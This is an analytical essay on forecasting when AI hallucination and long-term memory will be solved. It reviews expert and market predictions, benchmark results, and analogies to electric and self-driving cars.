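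Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and identified eight limitations of current systems, along with evidence that would indicate progress on each. New evidence of this kind can appear every month, whereas LEAP's question will have no answer until the vote in 2031. But a test result can't settle whether a limitation still matters in practice, which is what LEAP's question is about.

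### Betting on a fix

Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet mostly with play money, has hosted markets on whether hallucination would be "fixed" by the end of 2025 and by the end of 2028. Unlike LEAP's percentages, the prices in these markets are probabilities, so a price of 35% means that traders as a group give "yes" a 35% chance. A high price reflects optimism about hallucination, whereas a high LEAP forecast reflects concern.

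The word "fixed" is difficult to interpret because it could mean anything from no errors at all to errors that no longer limit use. The creator of a Manifold market usually also decides how it resolves, so traders have to predict the creator's judgement as well as the technology.

Suppose traders see a 10% chance that models will meet a strict standard by the deadline, in which case the creator would certainly declare the problem fixed. Suppose they also see a 25% chance that the creator would do so anyway, out of admiration for how much models have improved. The price should then be

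0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5%.

More than two thirds of this price reflects the chance that the market's creator will be lenient, so the price alone could make traders seem more hopeful about the technology than they are. LEAP's vote also depends on judgement, but no single panelist can decide it.

The evidence from late 2025 would not have satisfied a strict market creator, since even the leading model on AA-Omniscience gave many wrong answers. A lenient one could have cited the low rate of major errors that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 with web access.

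If the markets for 2025 and 2028 used the same standard, and a problem once fixed stayed fixed, the later deadline should always have had the higher price. The difference between the two prices would be the probability that traders assigned to a fix in the three years between the deadlines. If the markets' creators used different standards, the difference would mean little. Traders also have weak incentives to correct a mistaken price on a distant deadline, because they may have to wait years for their winnings.

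Market creators could avoid most disputes by specifying a benchmark, its edition and a score. The edition matters because switching to a new one, as AA-Omniscience did in October 2026, can lower a model's score even when the model has not changed.

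## What have individual experts predicted, and how have they fared?

Executives who predicted when hallucination would end have so far chosen dates that were too early. Sceptics who called the problem permanent have been right up to now, but most gave no date by which their claim could be tested. Expert panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks with checkable answers. Dated predictions about persistent memory are rarer, and the most explicit one depends on a guess about the size of the discovery still needed.

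### New Delhi, June 2023

In June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected to get the problem of hallucination to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). He was visiting a university in New Delhi and answering a question from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist there who uses language models to invent recipes, where a single made-up ingredient can ruin a dish.

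That put the deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. Altman did not say how he would measure "much better", and OpenAI's results in those months were mixed. In April 2025, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the earlier o1 on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. The GPT-5 models, one of which abstained far more often than its predecessor, arrived in August 2025, so on a generous reading the improvement came a couple of months late. The claim that people would stop talking about hallucination was wrong, since the rise in o3's rate made dozens of headlines before the deadline passed.

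Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She argued that a language model only ever selects plausible strings of words, so when its text is true, "that is by chance". She set no deadline. She allowed that developers could tune models to be right more often, so falling error rates don't refute her. If "fixed" means no errors at all, she has been right so far.

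Bender's reason has held up less well than her conclusion. A model that was right only by chance could not distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, but GPT-5-thinking-mini did so to some extent in which questions it declined. Bender also predicted, more specifically, that the remaining errors would fall in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice them. This fits both the theorem on rare facts and GPT-4's poor accuracy about little-known people.

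Altman and Bender could both be right about hallucination, because a problem can get much better without going away, though people often cite them as opposites. Their disagreement was the basis for the Manifold market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* In November 2025, its traders put the chance of a fix at 8%. Those odds count against a fix, but Altman had promised only an improvement.

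The least striking forecast in O'Brien's report has been the most accurate so far. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, didn't know whether models would ever be perfect, but thought they would probably keep getting better.

### A bet at 20%

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, went further than Altman and predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction and later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still gets things wrong 20% of the time.

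We have that definition only from Marcus, and under it the outcome depends on the test. Suleyman would have won the bet on ordinary questions with web access, where OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses, well below 20%. He would have lost it on AA-Omniscience's hard questions without tools, where even the cautious Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 22% wrongly in November 2025. Marcus objected that a provider of news or medical information can't be wrong a fifth of the time. By that standard, an error rate just under 20% would have fulfilled the prediction but still been too high.

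Suleyman's later statements are softer. In his forecast for 2025 in *Agents of action*, he promised AI that would be "way smarter and more accurate" but gave no figure. In December 2025, as head of Microsoft's AI division, he told Bloomberg (2025) that a feature that shops and clicks through web pages for the user "doesn't always get it right" and was still in a development mode.

Crovitz also made his own forecast that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. Almost any improvement would make that forecast true. He argued that developers have a strong commercial incentive to supply trustworthy information because the companies and governments that pay for their models insist on it. Some LEAP experts made a similar argument two years later. Crovitz had an interest in the matter because he helps run NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft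 for use in its chatbot.

### "Within a year"

Raza Habib, the founder of the London start-up Humanloop, made the shortest forecast and gave the most technical reason for it. In April 2024, he told a conference that hallucination would take less than a year to solve (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He pointed out that a model's confidence matches its accuracy surprisingly well until developers train it on human preferences, so they would only have to preserve that match.

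The prediction failed, since its deadline passed in the same month that OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with their higher hallucination rates. The mechanism behind it was sound, though, because GPT-4 had lost calibration in this way. Habib left out the incentive to guess, which better calibration alone doesn't remove. Calibration also doesn't supply missing facts, so even a model that used it perfectly would have to leave many questions unanswered.

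Habib added that the technology could be useful without a solution to the problem. Search engines return some poor links, and people have learned to work with that. He also wanted models to propose strange new ideas that something else could filter. His point about usefulness is close to LEAP's definition of a serious limitation.

### How sceptics keep score

Marcus, who reviews his own predictions every year, judged in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that his forecasts for 2024 had held up, including the one that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and noted that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations". Benchmarks from the time also show that GPT-5 still hallucinated.

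This record is less informative about 2030 than it looks. Marcus judges his own predictions, and "robust" has no numerical definition. Repeated one-year predictions that a hard problem will persist can also be mostly right without showing when it will be solved. Someone who predicted every January from 2024 through 2030 that hallucination would last another year would be right six times out of seven even if developers solved it in 2030.

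At a software conference in 2026, Marcus argued that pure language models are fundamentally limited and need to be combined with symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. He added that the big AI companies had already begun to do this without saying so, and named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example. If a language model that runs and tests its code counts as a hybrid, Marcus and many of the optimists expect improvement from the same kind of system, though they would still disagree about the language model on its own. LeCun's position is harder to reconcile with current products, because his argument about compounding errors leads him to reject token-by-token generation itself.

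According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy criticised "over-predictions in the industry" in October 2025 and put artificial general intelligence (AGI) about a decade away. AGI is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. His estimate still implies that whatever memory AGI requires will arrive by the mid-2030s.

### Plans for memory, without dates

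Leaders of the large laboratories have been vaguer about memory than they once were about hallucination. Khoja and Hiscott quote statements that three of them made in August 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing capability. Altman, talking about GPT-6, said "People want memory." Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a model could update its weights while it reads, and said many ideas close to existing ones might produce continual learning.

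None of these remarks includes a deadline. Altman was talking about demand, and OpenAI has since met some of it with ChatGPT's new memory system of June 2026. Amodei described a change to the model itself, and no major assistant is known to work that way yet.

A commenter in the online discussion *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* saw a tension in how AI leaders talk about AGI, because Hassabis listed several unsolved research problems and seemed unsure whether the list was complete, yet expected AGI fairly soon. The commenter proposed forecasting each missing capability separately. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, however, argues that nobody can predict when basic research will succeed. It lists six problems on which it says language models have made no progress, including continual learning and reliability. That claim is hard to reconcile with the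 fall in error rates on short factual questions since 2025, but the argument about timing is more persuasive for continual learning, where no comparable trend exists.

### Two gaps in GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and 32 colleagues including Marcus, includes tests for each ability it scores, which could help in judging such a forecast. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding hallucinations and for memory storage.

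Of the ten points for storage, four are for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Every test runs in a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off. In one, a user tells the assistant to use a certain style of punctuation, and the assistant must still use it without a reminder after a week's worth of other experiences. In another, it must recall a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

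An instruction to report in euros would fall under the same one-point item as the punctuation rule. GPT-5 scored zero on that item, although ChatGPT could already save such preferences at the time. This is probably because of what Hendrycks and colleagues count as memory. They call long context windows and RAG "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and they suggest adding a small set of weights that are continually adjusted through experience. An assistant that keeps excellent notes might therefore satisfy LEAP's panel in 2031 and still score poorly on this test.

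A model earns the four points for hallucination if its hallucination rate on SimpleQA is below 5% without tools. If that rate is a share of all questions, as Khoja and Hiscott's figures for GPT-5 imply, a model could pass by declining every question, though it would lose points for general knowledge elsewhere.

### From gaps to a date

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Laura Hiscott sorted these gaps by the size of the advance each would need: "business-as-usual" engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" like the arrival of pre-trained transformers. They placed hallucination in the first category and long-term memory in the second. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

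| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 fails the tests of storage and hallucination | Measurement |
| Ordinary engineering can reduce hallucination | Measurement: Anthropic's models already hallucinated far less than OpenAI's on SimpleQA |
| Memory needs one breakthrough, about the size of the first reasoning models | Judgement, based on the laboratories' interest and on ideas such as Amodei's |
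| The breakthrough will probably come by 2028 and very probably by 2030 | Judgement, with no measured rate of progress behind it |

The claim about hallucination has fared well in its first year. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 5% of questions incorrectly and about 59% correctly. AA-Omniscience is a different test from SimpleQA, so this doesn't prove that Carbon would earn the four points, but it shows that a model can keep its errors close to the required level without refusing to answer nearly everything.

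The essay offers no such comparison for memory because, when it was published, no model had scored any points on storage, so there was no better model to cite and no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott call this the most uncertain gap, both in when and how researchers will close it. The size of the missing discovery is also hard to judge in advance, since people knew how large a step the first reasoning models were only after seeing them work.

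Because of how the score is calculated, nearly all of this uncertainty carries over into the final forecast. To score above 95, a model must lose fewer than five points. It could lose all four points for hallucination and still pass, but it needs more than five of the ten points for storage. Khoja's 80% forecast for 2030 therefore implies at least an 80% chance that storage will be mostly solved by then. If everything else had a 90% chance of being ready in time, memory would need an 89% chance once the rest was in place, which is high for a discovery that nobody has made.

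Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the scoring gives the ten abilities equal weight, so a system could collect nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own total and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it. The criticism applies to GPT-5's 57 points, but a model with no memory at all could not score above 95, as the forecast requires.

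In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja said the latest models had made him more confident, though he kept the same probabilities. He didn't say which abilities had improved. Better scores in vision or reasoning would close some of the gaps without bringing the discovery needed in memory any closer.

### Expert panels that expected too little

Forecasters who underestimate AI are at least as easy to find as executives who oversell it. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls that between about 2018 and 2021 he regarded language models as toys with no practical use, and thought next-token prediction couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He writes that researchers have often been wrong about what language models could never do, and that existing models had sometimes already done it.

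LEAP's experts have made the same kind of mistake in numerical forecasts. The table shows three of their median forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute has compared with later results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time.

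| What the experts forecast | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| The same score by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33%, about five years early |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

The first two rows make the experts look worse than they should. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard part contained only 15 problems, so 33% means that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%. The time horizon is firmer evidence. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and before the survey closed it had risen more than four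 fifths of the way to the median forecast for December.

An earlier study by the institute, published in September 2025, found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, in mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. Given this consistent pattern, such a panel's median forecast for a benchmark score is probably too low.

Altman, Suleyman and Habib erred in the opposite direction partly because they chose their own questions, whereas a panel has to answer whatever the institute asks. All three ran companies that stood to gain from confidence in language models, and journalists had more reason to report a bold claim than a dull one. They also predicted that problems would be "eliminated" or "solved". A benchmark score can rise by any amount, but those words describe an end point, and progress on a problem can be fast for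 years without reaching it.

The panel's underestimates don't make Khoja's 2030 date a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the likely year at 2050 if that happens. That definition of AGI is much stricter than Khoja's, since it requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't predict automation. The two dates are therefore compatible, although the experts' record on benchmarks suggests treating 2050 with some caution.

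### Why scores in code and mathematics don't transfer

Experts' forecasts about programming were too slow, but their forecasts about hallucination and memory may not be, because progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. Its developers gave an earlier model many hard problems, rewarding whatever it had done when the answers were right and discouraging it when they were wrong. This works for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but there is no comparable test for a long answer about a patient's treatment or a minor historical figure.

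Checking also helps when people use the model. If a coding agent invents a function, the program fails, and the agent can look up the right one. Carlini argues that made-up answers are therefore not a major obstacle in programming. But a score measured after these corrections reflects only the errors the model didn't catch, so it doesn't show how often the model would mislead someone who couldn't run the answer.

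Better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts either, as o3's results on PersonQA showed. Progress in coding is still relevant, because better agents write better searches and check more of what they find. It is good evidence about work that can be turned into a checkable task, but weaker evidence about other work.

Memory is also hard to improve because feedback is slow. A developer can score a million programming answers in a day, but it takes a year to learn whether an assistant still applies a client's instructions after a year of real work. That leaves time for four consecutive trials between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Simulated conversations are quicker, and *A Definition of AGI* allows for them by specifying 48 hours' "worth" of experiences in its tests. But a simulation contains only the changes its designers thought of, and 48 hours is a short period over which to test memory.

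## What does the history of electric cars tell a forecaster?

A forecaster can't use the history of electric cars to date the end of hallucination or forgetting. Carmakers knew in 1900 that the battery was the weak part. About ninety years passed before a much better one went on sale, and roughly twenty more before it was cheap enough to start spreading in ordinary cars. Pessimists and optimists can both cite that record, depending on which year they start from. Electric cars are a fairly close comparison for the cost of storing memories but a poor one for hallucination, which is better compared to self-driving cars.

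### From a third of the market to almost nothing

American factories made about 4,200 cars in 1900. By the count historians usually cite, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol, so 38% were electric. Electric cars were quiet and started without a hand crank, but their lead-acid batteries were heavy, took hours to charge and ran down after a few dozen miles. These limits were tolerable in cities but a serious handicap elsewhere.

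Carmakers fixed the defects of petrol cars faster than those of electric cars. Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Cadillac replaced the hand crank with an electric starter in its 1912 cars. The US Department of Energy's history of the electric car gives the prices that year as $650 for a petrol car and $1,750 for an electric roadster. By 1935, electric cars had almost disappeared. Thomas Edison had promised a better battery, a nickel-iron one, and put it on sale in 1903. He withdrew it a year later because cells leaked and lost capacity, and he did not have a reliable version until about 1909.

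The next serious attempt began in 1990, when California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of their sales there emission-free by 1998 and 10% by 2003. General Motors responded with the EV1, which travelled well under 100 miles on its original lead-acid battery. The company built just over 1,100 EV1s. California dropped the 1998 target in 1996, and General Motors later took the cars back and crushed most of them.

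The lithium-ion cell changed this. Sony brought it out in 1991 for portable electronics, five years before the EV1 appeared, but nobody could yet afford to fill a car with such cells. The 2008 Tesla Roadster used almost 7,000 small laptop-type cells and had a range of about 245 miles.

The cell mattered so much because of weight and price. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) uses a Tesla Model 3 with an 80 kWh battery and a range of 310 miles as its standard electric car. A lead-acid battery stores about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so an 80 kWh one would weigh about 2.3 tonnes, more than the rest of the car. A lithium-ion pack weighs about half a tonne. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, packs cost roughly $1,200 per kWh in 2010 and $115 in 2024. At those prices, an 80 kWh pack would have cost $96,000 in 2010 and $9,200 in 2024.

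The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold worldwide in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars. In the United States the share was about 10%, even counting plug-in hybrids. On that measure, electric cars had still not regained the share of the American market they held in 1900.

### Three lessons from one history

*A known defect can last for decades.* Edison, the carmakers and their customers all knew what was wrong with the battery, and that knowledge did not produce a better one. But demand was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because once petrol cars were cheap and easy to start, few people needed an electric one and carmakers had little reason to pay for battery research. Language models have no such rival, and their developers have far more money to spend on the problem than battery makers had in 1920. The ninety-year wait for a better battery is therefore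 a poor guide to how long they will take.

*With a new component, fixing a defect can become a matter of steadily cutting costs.* A forecaster who studied lead-acid batteries in 1985 would have found slow improvement and no way to build a car with a 300-mile range. The better cell came from another industry, which wanted lighter video cameras. After 1991, forecasters had to estimate how soon a practical long-range car would become affordable, which is much easier than predicting whether one was possible. The optimists in LEAP, the expert panel, treat retrieval and checking programs as components of this kind. Those who call for new architectures think the component has yet to appear.

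A product can succeed before its defect is fixed. *From Electrochemical Energy Storage to Next-Generation Intelligent Battery Technologies for Electric Vehicles* (2025) still describes a growing gap between conventional batteries and what future electric vehicles will need. People bought electric cars anyway, because most daily journeys are short and many owners can charge at home overnight. A forecaster who expected high sales only after batteries matched petrol tanks would have failed to predict the first year in which sales reached 17 million. This lesson applies most directly to LEAP's question about serious limitations.

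### Counting from 1900, 1991 or 2010

A starting date settles much of a forecast before any analysis begins. The bluntest way to use a long record is a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. It assumes only that we come upon a problem at a random point in its life, so that the share of its life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the problem is *a* years old, then

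chance that it ends within *t* more years = t ÷ (a + t).

A forecaster in 2010 who counted from 1900 would have given the battery problem an 11% chance of ending by 2024. One who counted from 1991 could have used price data. In 2021, Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik reconstructed the record of lithium-ion cells and found that prices fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. The table applies each starting date to the battery, treating pack prices as if they moved in step with cell prices.

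| Record starts in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Made in 2010: an 11% chance that the problem ends by 2024 | Over a fifth of new cars were electric in 2024, though the range problem had not fully gone |
| 1991 | Made in 2010: $171 per kWh in 2024 | About $115 |
| 2010 | Made in 2024: $42 per kWh in 2030, if prices keep falling by 15% a year | Not yet known |

Starting from 1991 gives the most accurate forecast, though it still underestimates progress. Starting from 2010 may overestimate it, since prices cannot keep falling at that rate once raw materials make up most of the remaining cost.

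A forecaster has just as much choice of start date with language models. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989, which makes the problem about 37 years old. By Gott's rule, it has a 10% chance of ending by the close of 2030. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when forgetting became a commercial nuisance, raises the chance to 52%, even though the technology is the same in both calculations.

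Measured trends in hallucination are no steadier. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on PersonQA at twice the rate of o1. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from 49 per 100 with GPT-5 to 24 per 100 with Claude Fable 5.1 ten months later. If they kept halving every ten months, they would drop below 1 per 100 by the end of 2030. Each trend is based on only two data points, and GPT-5 and Fable come from different companies.

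### How far hallucination resembles a battery

Battery progress can be measured in kilowatt-hours. Buyers pay for them, the unit is the same in 2024 as in 1991, and more of them always means more range. Hallucination is measured by several error rates, which can move in opposite directions. To plot progress on a single curve, a forecaster must first choose a penalty for false answers, and a hospital will choose a different one from a marketing firm.

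A battery's chemistry also limits how much energy each kilogram can hold, so engineers could tell that lead-acid would never power a light long-range car. Theorems establish a minimum error rate for base models, but this limit is less strict than a battery's because a model can avoid it by abstaining or by looking the fact up.

A learning curve needs something that improves through repetition. With each doubling of battery output, manufacturers learned to waste less material and run faster lines. The nearest equivalent for a language model is use, which exposes errors that the developer can then correct. In LEAP rationales published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), several panelists expect such a cycle for self-driving taxis, where wider deployment yields data that makes the cars safer. This cycle should work less well for hallucination because a reader who believes a false date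 won't report it, whereas a car's sensors record a collision.

Language models most resemble electric cars in having components that can be replaced. Developers can swap a search engine or a checking program without retraining the model, much as Tesla could buy better cells. However, the part they can replace may not be the expensive one. Suppose a legal memo costs $2 to generate and $200 of a lawyer's time to check. If the price of generation falls by 90%, the total drops from $202 to $200.20. In the 80 kWh car, a similar fall in the price of the battery saved almost $87,000. Cheaper models will save little as long as people have to do the checking, so the component to watch is a checking program that a lawyer would trust enough to stop rereading the memos.

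### How far memory resembles a battery

Part of the memory problem does have a unit, and it is the part that LEAP's experts tended to call engineering. Bytes stored and seconds per answer are as well defined as kilowatt-hours. The cache for a working year of text, about 4.1 TB on one published design, is simply a quantity of hardware. If the hardware became 20% cheaper each year, the bill for it would fall by about 61% between now and the end of 2030, even if engineers found no further way to shrink the cache. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, regard trends in computing resources as one of the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. (Language models drafted most of that text, and the researchers, who work at RAND, directed, checked and revised it.)

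The theoretical limit is also far off, because the theorem on growing memory applies to the cache and not to the much smaller text from which the cache is computed. Persistent memory is in a similar position to lithium-ion cells in 1991, which were too expensive for cars but faced no chemical obstacle.

Cost was never the only complaint about AI memory, though. A system with free storage could still recommend a doctor in Leeds to someone who has moved to Bristol. No learning curve exists for updating old entries or for bringing up the right one without being asked. OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT's new memory show a large gain in these skills, but they cover only two versions of one product.

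An external store is an even better example of a replaceable component than a checker. In the 2026 tests, developers raised accuracy by replacing a fixed retrieval step with an agent that could open and search files, without changing the underlying model. Continual learning has no such component, because no available module yet lets a model gain skill from a year of leases without losing other skills.

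In February 2024, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* listed persistence across sessions and continual learning among the things that most AI systems completely lacked. Two and a half years later, the large assistants all keep something between sessions, even if unreliably, but none is known to learn continually by changing its weights. A forecaster in 2024 who treated "memory" as one problem with one date would have predicted persistence too late and possibly continual learning too early.

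### Self-driving cars and the last rare failure

Electric cars had an obvious weakness that every driver noticed every day. People's distrust of fluent chatbots is closer to the problem with self-driving cars, which can handle thousands of journeys well and then misjudge a pedestrian.

Forecasts for self-driving cars were as confident as those for hallucination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that *Business Insider* expected in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and several carmakers had also named 2020 as their target. The US transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, predicted in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would be operating across the country by 2021. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*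 (2022) compares his forecast with the views of car executives in 2019, who thought driverless cars were several years away because human behaviour was so hard to anticipate.

Rare failures cause delay because they take a long time to find and even longer to rule out. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the standard for safety-critical tasks as about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and describes it as out of reach for current AI components. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, a tester therefore needs about 3/λ hours without a failure, which is 300 million hours for this standard. One LEAP panelist expected the robotaxi company Waymo to have 3,500 cars by 2026. If each drove for 12 hours a day, the fleet would need almost 20 years to reach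 that total.

Human drivers do not meet that standard either. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, or very roughly one per 2.8 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. The same fleet could show with confidence that it matches that record after about half a year without a death. Requiring the fleet to be "safe enough for a machine" rather than "as good as a person" therefore makes the wait more than 30 times longer. People who judge hallucination are divided between the same two standards.

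Companies eventually launched robotaxis by restricting where they drive. A vehicle at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation needs no human help, but it drives itself only within set conditions, such as a mapped city without snow, which is a form of abstention. FRI estimated that such vehicles provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and in mid-2025 it asked its panel to forecast the share in later years.

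| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7% | 20% |
| Median superforecaster | 2% | 8% |
| Median member of the public | 5% | 12% |

Going from 0.27% to 20% in six years requires about one doubling a year. Some panelists saw a pace close to that in Waymo's record, and one noted that the company was more than doubling annually. Sceptics replied that each new city needs its own adjustments and that at every past stage the technology had looked closer than it was. Even careful extrapolation can easily go wrong here. One panelist projected a Waymo fleet of 104,000 cars at the end of 2030 and a market share of 18%, but at the panelist's own assumption of 13.6 rides per car per day, the share would be only about 10%.

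Another LEAP expert used the case as a warning about AI in general. After more than 15 years of research and over $100 billion, companies are still scaling up Level 4 taxis. So money and demand do not guarantee fast progress when a product has to be right nearly every time. How much this warning applies to hallucination depends on how reliable a model has to be. If a model errs on 5% of hard questions and its error rate halves every ten months, which is a generous assumption, the rate will fall to 1% in about two years and to one in a million in about thirteen.

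The analogy is too pessimistic for most uses of language models. People can check a memo before using it, whereas a car has only a fraction of a second to avoid a collision. Developers can therefore sell a fallible model years before they could sell an equally fallible driving system. The analogy fits better as models act without supervision, for example by sending payments or changing patients' records, because such actions leave less time for checking.

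Safeguards also use resources. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* simulated the loss of range when an electric car powers the computers and sensors that drive it. In mixed driving, the median loss was 9% with laser sensors and 4% without them. In city driving, it was 14% and 11%. The paper's conclusion, as its title indicates, is that such losses are bearable. A language model similarly takes more time and computing power if it checks each answer and searches its memory, and users of a fast chatbot may be less tolerant than drivers.

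Mitchell describes a further risk, that failed promises can cut off funding. In the 1980s the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a backlash in which nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI, and about five years later such an "AI winter" came. If investors gave up on language models in 2028, progress on memory and hallucination could stall for reasons that trends in test scores would not have shown.

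### Reference classes and structured analogies

A reference class is a more reliable guide than a single precedent picked because it feels apt. It is a set of past cases chosen before looking at how they turned out. The forecaster finds out how long each case took, starts from the spread of those times, and adjusts for what is unusual about the new case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the 1970s because planners who think only about their own project tend to underestimate how long it will take.

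One LEAP panelist assembled a small class of this kind from computing. The integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, computers took about 25, and the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Counted from ChatGPT's release, those spans end between 2037 and 2052. But the class includes only successes, and its spans measure how long inventions took to influence society, not how long it takes to remove a defect. A better class for hallucination would contain known faults in products that people already used, including faults that nobody fixed.

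In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a more disciplined way to use precedents, called structured analogies. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the new one, rates how similar each is, and says which outcome it suggests for the new case. An administrator then works out the forecast from these, so the expert cannot adjust it to fit a hunch. In eight real conflicts, experts using unaided judgement predicted the outcome correctly 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

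These results support the procedure more than they support any forecast about AI. Green and Armstrong's experts predicted how people in a dispute would act, not when engineers would solve a problem, and they chose from a short list of outcomes. Still, the test suggests that a single precedent recalled from general reading is weak evidence, and electric cars are that kind of precedent for most people who write about language models. Someone who has built batteries or self-driving cars and can name several similar cases deserves more attention.

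The procedure also depends on getting the old outcome right. One LEAP panelist argued that people overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The panelist's example was that a 1995 forecast that online shopping would pass 5% of sales would have been far too high for 2000 and too low for 2010. According to the US Census Bureau, online shopping made up between 4 and 5% of American retail sales in 2010, so on that measure the forecast would still have been slightly too high. The general point may well be true, but the example supports only the claim about the short run.

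### What experience curves can and cannot predict

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to how much of it the world has made. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. If x is cumulative output,

cost = A × x^(−b),

where A is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Ziegler and Trancik found that lithium-ion cells became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in output, would then cut the price by 89%. The formula predicts cost from output, so a forecaster still needs a separate estimate of how fast output will grow. Moore's law is the simpler alternative, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

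Such curves have a good record. In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies, forecasting from each past date with only the data available by then. Wright's formula did best, with Moore's close behind. In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared forecasts from both kinds of formula, and from experts, with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The formulas were closer on average, and the actual cost fell within their range of uncertainty much more often than within the experts' range. Nearly all the forecasts, from formulas and experts alike, underestimated progress.

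LEAP's median forecasts for AI benchmarks have also been too low, and one current forecast will soon test the comparison. In spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that models could complete at that success rate took 1.5 hours. A LEAP panelist had earlier estimated that this length was growing by 4 to 10 times a year. Even at the slower rate, models would reach eight hours in about 15 months, in the middle of 2027. If the energy results carry over to AI, the date from this simple trend is more likely to be right than the experts' forecast.

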